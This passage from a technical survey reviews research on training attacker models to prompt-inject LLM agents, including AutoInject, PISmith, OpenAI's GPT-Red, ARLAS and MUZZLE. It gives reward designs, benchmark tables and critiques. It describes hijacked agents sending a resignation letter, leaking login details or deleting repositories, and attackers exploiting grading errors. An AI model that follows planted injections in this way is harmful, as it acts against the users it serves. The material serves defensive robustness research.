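$r^{\text{sec}}$ indicates whether the agent carried out the injected goal, and $r^{\text{util}}$ indicates whether it completed the user's task. An attacker who cannot observe the user's task leaves out $r^{\text{util}}$. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.8 during the first tenth of the query budget and falls in steps to 0.1 for the second half. At first, a confident verdict from the judge can therefore add as much to the reward as an actual hijacking.

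The judge rarely gives two failed texts exactly the same score, so the advantages in a group of failures are no longer all zero. But GRPO enlarges small differences in these scores, just as it does with a small formatting reward. If eight failures score between 0.48 and 0.52, the best and worst of them get advantages of ordinary size, whether or not the differences are meaningful. The judge's scores also don't take the target's response into account, so they help only if they match the target's weaknesses.

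The attacker is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model that adds at most 30 tokens after a fixed template. Chen and colleagues train it separately on each pair of a user task and an injected goal, running the target up to 260 times in groups of eight. Training stops early if an injection hijacks the agent and the user's task also succeeds. Used this way, AutoInject is more like the searches in the previous sections than like RL-Hammer, because nothing learned on one pair carries over to the next.

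Chen and colleagues also built a control that uses the same reward without a learned policy. It replaces 30% of the tokens in the best text so far at random and keeps the result if the score improves. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo. The rates cover all 949 cases for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested on the 144 banking cases through a service that adds its own filter.

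| Target | Best template | Random mutation | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

Random mutation is a more informative baseline than a template because it has the same query budget as the learned policy, while a template is a single fixed text. The learned policy's success rate is only three to six points higher than random mutation's on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it is 24 points higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash and more than twice as high on GPT-5-nano.

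It is also unclear how much of the 58% to credit to the learned text because the paper is inconsistent about its fixed template, which is the bare request in the main text but the "important message" template in the appendix. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the bare request hardly ever succeeds by itself, while the "important message" template is the best of the templates.

The ablations used the banking cases:

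| Version of AutoInject | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Training without the judge | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Judge without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Without training or the judge, the program samples texts from the small model and keeps the best. This hijacks GPT-4.1-nano in nine cases out of ten, so we can learn little about the method from this target. On GPT-5-nano, the judge alone adds two percentage points to the success rate and training alone adds about eight, but the two together add 19. The judge is evidently most useful as a source of training signal. The size of its contribution is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals for training with the judge (29% to 45%) and without it (19% to 33%) overlap.

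Chen and colleagues also report that agents often completed more of the users' tasks when attacked than when not. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 75.0% to 98.5%. The researchers attribute the increase to the utility term in the reward. A simpler explanation is their scoring rule, which gives full credit for a case if the agent also completed the user's task during any successful attack. An agent that often fails a task has a good chance of completing it at least once in many attempts, regardless of the injection's wording.

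### Does training beat search?

On the banking cases, AutoInject's success rate against GPT-5-nano was 36.6%, compared with 13.9% for Chen and colleagues' own version of the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues. The two methods performed about equally on small open models. On Qwen3-4B, AutoInject reached 42.5% and evolutionary search 40.0%, a difference of two cases out of 80. Both reached 35.0% on Gemma3-4B. Chen and colleagues conclude that a learned policy is more useful against harder targets.

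However, their version of evolutionary search was much weaker than the original. To make the comparison fair, they gave it the same 1.5-billion-parameter generator as AutoInject and 260 runs per case, whereas the original had a much stronger generator, 800 runs and written feedback. In their ablation, sampling from the small generator without evolution succeeded in 17.4% of the same cases, so evolving its texts appears to have gained nothing. A model of that size may be unable to work out what to change from a list of scored attempts, which weight updates don't require it to do. The result is good evidence that training is the better way to use a small attacker, but it doesn't show how training compares with evolution when the generator is strong.

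The comparison with TAP has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues compare AutoInject's 42.5% on Qwen3-4B with 36.6% for TAP, which Hofer and colleagues obtained with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model. With GPT-5, TAP reached 44.6%. AutoInject therefore scored higher only when TAP used the weaker attacker model, and 80 cases are too few to distinguish its result from either TAP result. The result is still notable because a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model performed about as well as an untrained frontier model, although AutoInject could try 260 texts per case and TAP at most 105.

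### PISmith: staying random until something works

Yin and colleagues attribute the failure of plain GRPO to a loss of entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When successes are rare, GRPO trains the attacker to repeat the few injections that happened to work. Its outputs become nearly identical, so the injections in a group succeed or fail together, the advantages vanish, and the attacker stops improving before it finds an injection that works widely.

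The KL penalty contains a partial remedy, which becomes visible when it is split in two:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi_\phi) + H(\pi_\phi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Keeping the left side small encourages high entropy $H(\pi_\phi)$, which helps the search, but it also encourages low cross-entropy $H(\pi_\phi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which keeps the attacker close to a starting model with little knowledge of injections. RL-Hammer drops both terms. PISmith, a method by Yin and colleagues, keeps the entropy term and adjusts its weight according to how training is going.

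Let $\bar r$ be the average reward and $\tau = 0.5$ a threshold, and write $s = \max\big(0, (\tau - \bar r)/\tau\big)$ for the shortage of successes. It is 1 when everything fails and 0 once half of the injections work. PISmith uses it to set two quantities:

$$\beta = 0.001 + (0.01 - 0.001)\,s \qquad\qquad \gamma = 1 + (5 - 1)\,s$$

The first is the weight of the entropy bonus. The program adds $\beta H(\pi_\phi)$ to the objective, but only while the entropy is below 0.5. Without this cap, the bonus would dominate early in training, when little else moves the weights, and the attacker would drift into random tokens. The second multiplies the advantage of every successful injection and leaves the failures alone:

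$$\tilde A_i = \begin{cases} \gamma A_i & \text{if } r_i = 1 \\ A_i & \text{if } r_i = 0\end{cases}$$

In the example with one success in eight, $s$ is 0.75 and $\gamma$ is 4, so the success has an advantage of 10.6 instead of 2.65, while each failure stays at $-0.38$. The seven failures together balance the success in plain GRPO, but here the success outweighs them four to one. Yin and colleagues justify this by arguing that a success exposes a weakness the attacker can exploit again, while a failure only rules out one wording among a vast number.

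Neither change produces a training signal when every injection in a group fails, because there is no success to multiply. PISmith has to find its first successes by chance, and the entropy bonus keeps that chance from shrinking. In the main experiments, the attacker, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, made ten passes over 100 training cases and wrote 15 injections per case in each pass, which gives 1,000 groups. If one injection in a thousand worked, about 15 groups would contain a success. If one in ten thousand worked, only one or two groups would, and the method would probably fail. RL-Hammer and AutoInject could still learn in that situation if the rewards from the easy target or the judge favored injections that were closer to working on the real target.

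The ablation used 13 datasets without tools, covering question answering, document retrieval and long texts. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to ignore injections. A language model judged whether the target's answers followed the injected instruction. The table gives the average success rate for one attempt.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.05 |
| Weighting of successes, no entropy bonus | 0.09 |
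| Entropy bonus, no weighting | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.87 |

Weighting alone barely helps because there are hardly any successes to weight. Once the entropy bonus supplies some, weighting adds another 30 points. Plain GRPO kept the KL penalty, but PISmith's objective has none. If the version with weighting alone also lacked the penalty, dropping it made little difference here, unlike in Wen and colleagues' experiments. This may be because RL-Hammer's easy target provides plenty of early successes, so the penalty becomes the next obstacle, whereas this experiment had too few successes for the penalty to matter yet.

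Yin and colleagues also trained RL-Hammer with the same attacker model and data, and it averaged 0.48 on the 13 datasets. PISmith's lead is much smaller on InjecAgent, where it succeeded in 99% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 95% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 94% and 86% for RL-Hammer. The attackers for the 13 datasets trained on only one of them, so PISmith's advantage may lie more in generalizing to unfamiliar tasks than in breaking the cases it trained on.

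AgentDojo allows a rough comparison between PISmith and AutoInject. With a single attempt per case, PISmith succeeded in 62% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, 64% against GPT-4.1-nano and 24% against GPT-5-nano. AutoInject reached 50%, 48% and 11.5%, even with up to 260 attempts per case. PISmith had trained on half of the Workspace goals before the test and could apply what it learned to all the other cases. This suggests that learning across cases helps, but PISmith's attacker is also more than twice as large as AutoInject's and writes the whole injection instead of a 30-token addition.

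### When training pays for itself

A trained attacker is expensive to create and cheap to use. Yin and colleagues counted queries to the target over 1,700 test cases. PISmith needed 15,000 for training and ten per case afterwards, or 32,000 in all. TAP needs no training but used 48.3 per case on average, for a total of about 82,000. Training therefore becomes cheaper than TAP after roughly

$$\frac{15{,}000}{48.3 - 10} \approx 390 \text{ cases}$$

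A security team with a few dozen scenarios would use fewer queries by searching, but a developer who tests every new version of an agent on hundreds of cases would use fewer by training an attacker. With RL-Hammer's original settings, the 99,000 runs of the hard target alone would put the break-even point near 2,600 cases. Wen and colleagues say the number of queries is their method's main limitation and that a model provider might notice such traffic and ban the account. AutoInject, as run on AgentDojo, never reaches a break-even point because it restarts training for every case. It was allowed up to about 247,000 runs for the whole benchmark.

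### Learning from preferences and partial progress

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an attacker on pairs of texts, making the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without needing a reward for each text. Xu and colleagues applied it to web agents in 2024 with AdvAgent, one of the first trained attackers for agents. Wen and colleagues object that this approach takes several stages of training and that reliable preference labels for injections are hard to produce. If the labels record only success or failure, a case where every injection fails yields no pairs, so the attacker learns nothing from it, as with sparse rewards.

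Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, address this by rewarding partial progress. Their method, TrajRed, starts from a reference sequence of tool calls that achieves the injected goal. If the sequence has $L$ calls and the agent makes the first $M$ in order, possibly with other calls in between, the injection scores $M/L$. In one example, the attacker wants the agent to collect the messages from every Slack channel and post them to a website, which takes six calls. With a hand-written template, the agent listed the channels and read all four, but did not post the messages. A binary reward would be 0, while the progress score is $5/6 \approx 0.83$.

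For two injections on the same case, $x^+$ with the higher score and $x^-$ with the lower one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\Delta \cdot \log \text{sigmoid}\left( b\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(x^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\phi(x^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right]\right)$$

The bracket measures how much training has shifted the odds toward the better text, compared with the starting model, and $b$ sets how strongly the loss responds. The factor $\Delta$, which ordinary DPO doesn't have, is the difference between the two scores, so clear preferences count for more. The program discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.1.

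The attacker, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrites six hand-written templates to suit each case. Zhu and Yang collected ten rewrites of each template for each of 559 AgentDojo cases and tested them on the target, Qwen3-4B, in about 33,500 runs. These runs produced 16,143 pairs. The untrained attacker wrote all these texts, whereas with GRPO the attacker keeps generating new texts as it improves and learns from those as well.

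On 141 held-out cases, TrajRed's success rate averaged 41.8% over the four domains, compared with 34.9% for AdvAgent, 21.3% for the best template and 16.6% for RL-Hammer. About two-thirds of TrajRed's lead over AdvAgent comes from Slack, which has only 16 test cases but counts as much in the average as Workspace, which has 82. With each case weighted equally, the success rates are about 29% for TrajRed and 25% for AdvAgent.

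RL-Hammer's low score is weak evidence against reinforcement learning. Zhu and Yang's own attacker, which works from templates, scored 28.0% before any training, higher than RL-Hammer scored after training in their run. RL-Hammer has to write its injections without templates, and in this comparison it had the same limited training budget as the other methods.

The ablation isolates the effect of partial progress more clearly. Ordinary fine-tuning on successful examples gave 26.7%, slightly below the untrained attacker. DPO with only success and failure as labels gave 37.0%. Ranking by progress without the factor $\Delta$ did worse than DPO with those labels. Adding the factor, which gives large differences in progress more weight than small ones, raised the rate to 41.8%, about five points above DPO with only success and failure labels.

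This may be because the progress score is noisy. The agent would make some of the reference calls anyway for the user. The bare request never succeeded in the Slack domain, yet its average progress there was 24%. The score can also be low when an attack succeeds. RL-Hammer succeeded in 19.0% of its attempts in the Travel domain, but its average progress was only 11.9%. A success that followed the reference sequence would have scored 1, so the agent must sometimes have reached the injected goal by another route.

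## Training attacker and target together

The attackers in the previous section trained against targets that did not change. A developer can also train the target on the injections that worked, then have the attacker search for new ones. Researchers call it self-play when both models learn in the same training run. The attacker gets a reward for hijacking the target, and the target gets one for resisting the injection and finishing the user's task.

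Self-play can make rewards less sparse. When the two models are fairly evenly matched, some injections work and others fail, so both models have something to learn from. RL-Hammer gets a similar effect for the attacker by adding an easy target, but that target never becomes harder to attack.

Mickel Liu and colleagues (2025) used the idea to make chat models safer. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles, writing harmful requests and responding to them, while a reward model judges the result. They argued that when attackers probe a fixed model and developers then patch it, as is usual, the attackers end up specialized in weaknesses that have already been patched, and the developers always lag behind the attackers.

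### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning to hijack the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. Before choosing an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, usually several times. Outsiders never see the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI is counting on this advantage to find weaknesses before they do.

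In one example, the attacker planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the planted e-mail, sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and never wrote the reply. According to OpenAI, the attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps and has found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

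OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the injections that still work. It had already released one such version to all Atlas users when it published the account in December 2025. It also uses the attack records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The account gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

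### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the approach to many kinds of agent. Wallace and colleagues built its attack environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' general abilities. In ordinary training on the calendar question from the beginning, for example, the target looks up the event, reads the entry and answers, and a grader scores the answer. In the attack version, the software pauses the run when the calendar entry comes back and lets the attacker rewrite the event's description. The original grader still scores the answer, and a second check tests whether the target carried out the injected goal.

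Almost any task in which the target reads a file or a tool result can be converted this way, so the supply of attack environments grows with the supply of ordinary ones. GPT-Red's environments include web search, e-mail and calendar services, arbitrary function calls, and coding agents that work on local files. The injected goals include sending out simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. In some environments the attacker must use an image generator to put its injection into a picture, such as a banner on a web page that the target sees as a screenshot. If the picture replaces a document, it must keep the facts the user's task depends on. The training also covered direct prompt injections and jailbreaks.

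### What the attacker controls and sees

GPT-Red can change a single tool response or a small set of files, usually at a place chosen for it in advance. It cannot edit privileged files, such as the one containing a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original text of what it will edit. This makes it a single-task attacker in the classification by Hofer and colleagues.

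GPT-Red tests its draft attacks with the same query tool that OpenAI's untrained attacker used in the comparison with best-of-N sampling. The tool returns the target's response and can also return comments from judge models. Wallace and colleagues describe this as black-box access, but when the tool also returns token probabilities, the access is closer to the intermediate level that Nasr and colleagues defined.

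GPT-Red can also query the target from scripts it writes. In one direct-injection task, it ran several variants of an attack five times each before choosing one. In another, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible values.

An attacker with this much freedom could win by changing things that no outsider could change in practice. Programs and judge models therefore check each injection, for example whether it fits the format of the tool's output or stays within a length limit. An injection that fails a check earns no reward, even if it would have worked.

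The checks on the attack don't fix mistakes in grading the target, and OpenAI's attackers often exploited those mistakes in the direct-injection tasks. In one task, the system message banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program would then mark the reply as a violation, although the rule's author probably wouldn't have objected to it.

### The training loop

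Each round of self-play has seven steps:

1. **Sample an environment.** The program picks a conversation, a set of files and one of the target models.
2. **Set the attack.** It chooses where the injection will go and what the injected goal is, and gives the attacker the information it is allowed to have.
3. **Let the attacker work.** The attacker drafts injections, tests them with the query tool and submits one. The program discards the target's test runs.
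4. **Check validity.** An invalid injection gets a reward of zero.
5. **Resume the target.** The program inserts the injection and continues the target's run from that point.
6. **Compute the rewards.** The program checks whether the attack succeeded and whether the target completed the user's task.
7. **Update both models.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker and the target.

The details of the rewards vary between environments. In a simplified form, let $V$ be 1 if the injection is valid, $H$ be 1 if it hijacks the target and $U$ be 1 if the target completes the user's task, with each being 0 otherwise. Then

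$$r_{\text{attacker}} = V H \qquad\qquad r_{\text{target}} = (1-H)\,U$$

The two rewards are not exact opposites, because neither model receives a reward if the target ignores the injection but fails the user's task. The target is therefore not rewarded for avoiding injections by no longer reading e-mail.

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. It mixed in some ordinary training to keep GPT-Red good at following instructions. Wallace and colleagues say the run took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 series production models, which would make it the largest published safety training run of its kind. They don't give the amount, so the claim is hard to check.

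The best evidence that self-play improves on simpler training comes from smaller experiments on direct prompt injection. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the target learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the target, old or new. The attacker, at least, therefore seems to have improved overall, rather than repeating old strategies as each model forgot what it had learned earlier.

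The researchers also trained targets against attackers with fixed weights, with or without the query tool. Targets trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Attackers trained against a fixed target did well against that target but worse against others. Both these attackers and those trained by self-play with only one target were more prone to mode collapse. This is one reason to train with many targets.

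### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the scenarios from a late-2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or injected goals. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human competitors in 13%.

GPT-5.5 outperformed the humans only when it could query the target, so some of GPT-Red's lead over them probably comes from the query tool. GPT-5.5 with the tool is a better baseline for judging the training, and GPT-Red beat it even when both made the same number of queries. GPT-Red also tended to make more queries when it was free to choose.

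The second test used the ten data-theft tasks on which GPT-5.5 had stalled. GPT-Red had not trained on these tasks, and the coding agent under attack ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Over three independent runs each, GPT-Red succeeded at more of the tasks than GPT-5.5 with the same number of tokens. The test is fairly limited, with ten tasks and a small target model, but both attackers had the same tools, so it separates the effect of training from that of the tools.

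OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a real system, a vending-machine agent that Andon Labs had set up in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of it and practiced on a close simulation. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and canceling another customer's order. Its message included fake metadata suggesting it came from a trusted administrator.

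The vending-machine case shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live agent whose exact set-up the attacker doesn't know. But it is a single case, and it is closer to direct prompt injection than to planted text, because GPT-Red wrote to the agent as one of the people the agent served.

### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, so GPT-5.6 was not among the models trained alongside GPT-Red. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in the same way for previous models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

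Wallace and colleagues tested the resulting model in several ways:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition scenarios | GPT-Red, querying GPT-5.6 as it worked | ASR below 4% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Mostly strong attacks from earlier runs | Target succeeded in just over 50% to 89% of cases |
| The competition's original attacks | Human competitors | No successes, after correction of one grading error |
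| Direct injections that imitate the target's reasoning | An attacker specialized in this type | Target resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first two rows seem inconsistent, since an ASR below 4% means that attacks almost always fail, while a success rate just over 50% means that the model fails nearly half of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from how OpenAI selected the attacks. For one of the held-out sets, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's injections by how often they had worked against a target, then put the weaker half into GPT-5.6's training and kept the stronger half for the test. This test therefore excluded attacks that had rarely worked before, whereas the competition exercise counts every attempt, including weak ones.

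Suppose an attacker writes 100 injections, of which eight work half the time and the rest never work. The ASR is 4% over all 100 but 50% over the best eight. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, and the researchers don't say that they ranked the attacks on GPT-5.6 itself, but its selection also raises the ASR.

The tests also covered different tasks. The held-out set included agentic coding, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-5.6's robustness training, while the competition consisted of function-calling scenarios. The two measures may not be exact complements, because OpenAI defines the desired behavior as both ignoring the injection and solving the user's task. A target that resisted the injection but then made an ordinary mistake might count as a failure. Errors in labels and rewards also keep any model from reaching 100% on some of the tests.

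GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition scenarios, whereas the figure of under 4% is an average over attempts against GPT-5.6, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Wallace and colleagues report in the announcement that GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 0.05% of the time. They also report that the model's general abilities did not decline and that it didn't start refusing legitimate requests.

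### How much the results establish

OpenAI built the attacker, the target and most of the tests. The most serious problem is that it used GPT-Red both to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training and to test the result. GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognize the kinds of injections GPT-Red tends to write without becoming equally resistant to others. The human attacks from the competition are a partial check, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed. Human testers attacking GPT-5.6 itself would be a much harder test.

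It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which differ from it in many other ways, and reports no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The experiments with fixed attackers isolate the effect of self-play, but only for direct injection on a smaller model.

In the competition exercise, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that surround the model, and Wallace and colleagues note that this gives a higher ASR than real attackers would achieve against the product. They also caution that GPT-Red is not better than human testers in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. GPT-Red usually starts with a goal and a place for its injection, so it doesn't have to discover either.

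Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse. They can, however, test the same idea on open models at a much smaller scale.

### ARLAS

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, published such a test nine months before GPT-Red. Their system, ARLAS, came mostly from Google and trains an attacker and a web agent together. The agent receives invented personal data, such as an address and a password, and has up to five steps to complete a task on a simulated website. At each step, the attacker adds an injection to the page. The episode ends with one of three outcomes:

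| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks personal data | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

The researchers call this a zero-sum game, although both sides lose in the last row, so the attacker gains nothing by merely disrupting the agent's work. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which also uses joint training, instead gives its attacker the negative of the target's average reward. That reward depends on both safety and utility, so its attacker also benefits from disrupting the agent's work.

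The untrained models rarely succeeded at either attacking or completing tasks, so Wang, Li and colleagues first trained both the attacker and the agent to imitate successful episodes from larger models. They then trained both with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. In each round, the agent faced attackers drawn at random from all earlier versions, while the attacker faced only the newest agent. If the agent had faced only the newest attacker, it could have lost its resistance to an old attack, which the attacker could then have used again.

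With Gemma3 12B as the starting model for both roles, the ASR on new web tasks was as follows:

| Version of the attacker | Original agent | Fully trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 3% |
| After imitation | 16% | 11% |
| After 5 rounds | 29% | 19% |
| After 10 rounds | 44% | 25% |
| After 15 rounds | 55% | 37% |

Training the agent reduced the strongest attacker's success rate from 55% to 37%. It also raised the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 38% to 56%, although imitation alone had already raised it to 50%. But in this experiment, self-play improved the attacker more than it improved the agent's defenses. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when both were untrained and 37% of the time when both were fully trained.

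Wang and colleagues also compared ARLAS with simpler methods by testing each agent against the fully trained attacker. In this comparison, the attacker succeeded 34% of the time against the ARLAS agent, 41% against an agent that had trained without the earlier attackers, and 39% against one that had trained on injections from an evolutionary search with fixed weights. The ARLAS agent had an advantage because it had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker.

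On AgentDojo, a more neutral test, the benefit nearly disappeared. ASR fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma3 12B and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen3 14B. These low starting rates left little room to improve, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a substantial effect against stronger attacks.

### Adding demonstrations to self-play

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play and measured what each stage of training contributed. The attacker can inject several times during one task and see how the target responded to its earlier attempts. Each model trains against both current and old versions of the other. The target gets 1 point for completing the task safely, −0.2 for resisting the attack but failing the task, and −1 for being hijacked.

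They trained both models with PPO because GRPO took seven to eight times as long per training step in their experiments. Wen and colleagues had preferred GRPO partly because of the computation PPO requires, so which method is more efficient evidently depends on the set-up.

The target was Qwen3.5-9B, tested on 1,187 attacked cases from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. The original model had an attack success rate of 41.3%. Training it on fixed templates reduced this to 31.0%, and self-play reduced it to 25.8%. Training against an attacker that changed over time therefore lowered the rate by about five percentage points more than training on fixed attacks, a modest improvement given that it requires training a second model.

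The large improvement came afterwards. The researchers had the trained attackers challenge two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models resisted and completed the task, and fine-tuned the target on them. ASR fell to 0.2%. To find out whether self-play still mattered, they varied the starting model and the attacks used for the demonstrations, in a separate evaluation with these ASRs:

| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under trained attackers |
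|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| After self-play | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Self-play helped by preparing the target and by supplying attackers that drew out more useful demonstrations. One plausible explanation is that a demonstration shows the target how to finish the task with the injection present, while a reward only indicates that a run went wrong.

The 0.2% may not hold against other attackers. The attacker and target came from the same base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different attacker might find weaknesses that theirs missed. When GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks on the AgentLAB benchmark, ASR was 37.4% for the original model, 15.8% after self-play and 14.1% after the demonstrations. Self-play therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement against this unfamiliar attacker.

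The same experiments, run outside OpenAI, tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The trained attacker succeeded against it in 0.84% of cases, or about ten. But it succeeded in only about five cases against GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, so the result is not evidence for OpenAI's method in particular. The attacker had also not trained against either model.

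### Training in a simulated web

Self-play needs a large supply of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the target agent. OpenAI could draw on its existing training tasks, but smaller groups have fewer. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) invented tasks without building websites for them, by using a language model to predict what a web page will look like after each action. Another model writes the tasks and gets the highest reward for tasks the agent completes about half of the time. Once the agent has improved on these, an attacker is added to the training.

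In simpler designs, the attacker earns a reward whenever the agent fails, even if the attack did not cause the failure. To avoid this, Hashmi and colleagues start with a run in which the agent succeeded, replay it up to a chosen step, insert the injection and let the agent continue. The attacker earns a reward only if the agent then fails.

They then tested their agent, a model with four billion parameters, against Kimi-K3, a much more capable model that had taken no part in the training. The agent completed 30.7% of its tasks under attack, up from 23.0% before training, but it had also become better at the tasks themselves, completing 81.3% without an attack, up from 74.9%. The attacks lowered the original agent's completion rate by about 52 percentage points and the trained agent's by about 51. The trained agent kept 38% of its normal performance under attack, compared with 31% for the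 original, so training improved its resistance, but only a little.

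## Finding where in the agent's environment to attack

Most of the searches described so far are told where to put the injection. AgentDojo marks the locations with placeholders, and Yin and colleagues tell their attacker model where its text will appear. *AutoPI* (2026) uses separate code for each benchmark to place the injection and searches only for the text. A real website has many fields that an outsider could fill in, and the agent may never look at most of them. A few systems therefore search for the location as well.

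### How much the place matters

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, planted identical text in different places. They built 30 long tasks in which agents read 36 kinds of content, including web pages, calendars, Slack messages and files of code. For an injection at place $\ell$,

$$P(\text{success at } \ell) = P(\text{agent reads } \ell) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent reads } \ell)$$

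Guo and colleagues mainly report how readily an agent follows text it has read. On tasks built from AgentDojo, GPT-4o followed the injection 55% to 64% of the time when it was on a web page or in a review, and 19% to 36% when it was in an e-mail. Injections at the end of the text succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 40% at the start.

In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed injections in README and to-do files 2.6 times as often as the same injections in code or data files. Nearly all of the difference comes from two of the seven injected goals, reconnaissance and SQL injection. The task instructions may also have contributed, because they included skimming the project's documentation before starting.

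How often an agent reads a location can matter more than how often it follows the injections it reads there. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and to-do files in under 5% of its runs, and code and data files in 77% to 88%. Even if it followed every injection it read in a README, an attacker would do better with a data file if it followed more than about 6% of those it read there. The best place for an injection therefore depends on what the particular agent reads, which an attacker can learn by watching it work.

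### How MUZZLE searches a website

Syros, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, automated this for web agents. The operator supplies a user task, the user's login details and a list of injected goals. In one example, the user asks the agent to reply to open issues in a software repository, and the injected goal is to delete the repository. A program called the Explorer runs the target, and five language-model agents plan and judge the attack:

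1. **Record.** The Explorer runs the target on the user's task and saves every request to its model and every response. It also gives the target the injected goal as an ordinary task, to record which steps achieve it.
2. **Summarize.** The Summarizer reduces the record to a list of actions, each with the page element and web address involved.
3. **Rank.** The Grafter picks out elements where an attacker could plant text and scores each from 0 to 1. It considers whether the target will see the text, what privileges an attacker needs to write there, and how much text fits.
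4. **Mark the place.** The Dispatcher turns the top-ranked place into a plan, and another web agent posts a placeholder there through the site's normal interface. The Explorer then reruns the user's task to find the first request that contains the placeholder.
5. **Write.** The Payload Generator, a modified version of PAIR, puts candidate injections into that saved request and sends it to the target's model. A candidate is promising if the model's next step departs from the user's task.
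6. **Test and diagnose.** The Explorer plants a promising injection and runs the whole agent. The Judge decides whether the target ignored the injected goal, adopted it or completed it. If the target saw the injection but ignored it, the Payload Generator rewrites it. If the injection was missing or cut off, the search moves to the next place.

Step 5 saves a lot of time because testing each candidate takes one model call instead of a browser session. But a model that departs from the user's task for one step may return to it later, so a promising candidate still needs the full test.

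### What MUZZLE found

The main target was BrowserUse, an open-source web agent, running on GPT-4o. Syros and colleagues ran five searches for each goal, with these results:

| Site with the injection | Injected goal | Target adopted the goal | Target completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea (software repositories) | Delete the repository | 3 | 1 |
| Gitea | Add an unauthorized collaborator | 4 | 2 |
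| Gitea | Set up notifications that leak activity | 4 | 0 |
| Postmill (forum) | Delete the user's account | 5 | 1 |
| Postmill | Post a scam link | 3 | 2 |
| Postmill | Reveal the user's login details | 4 | 4 |
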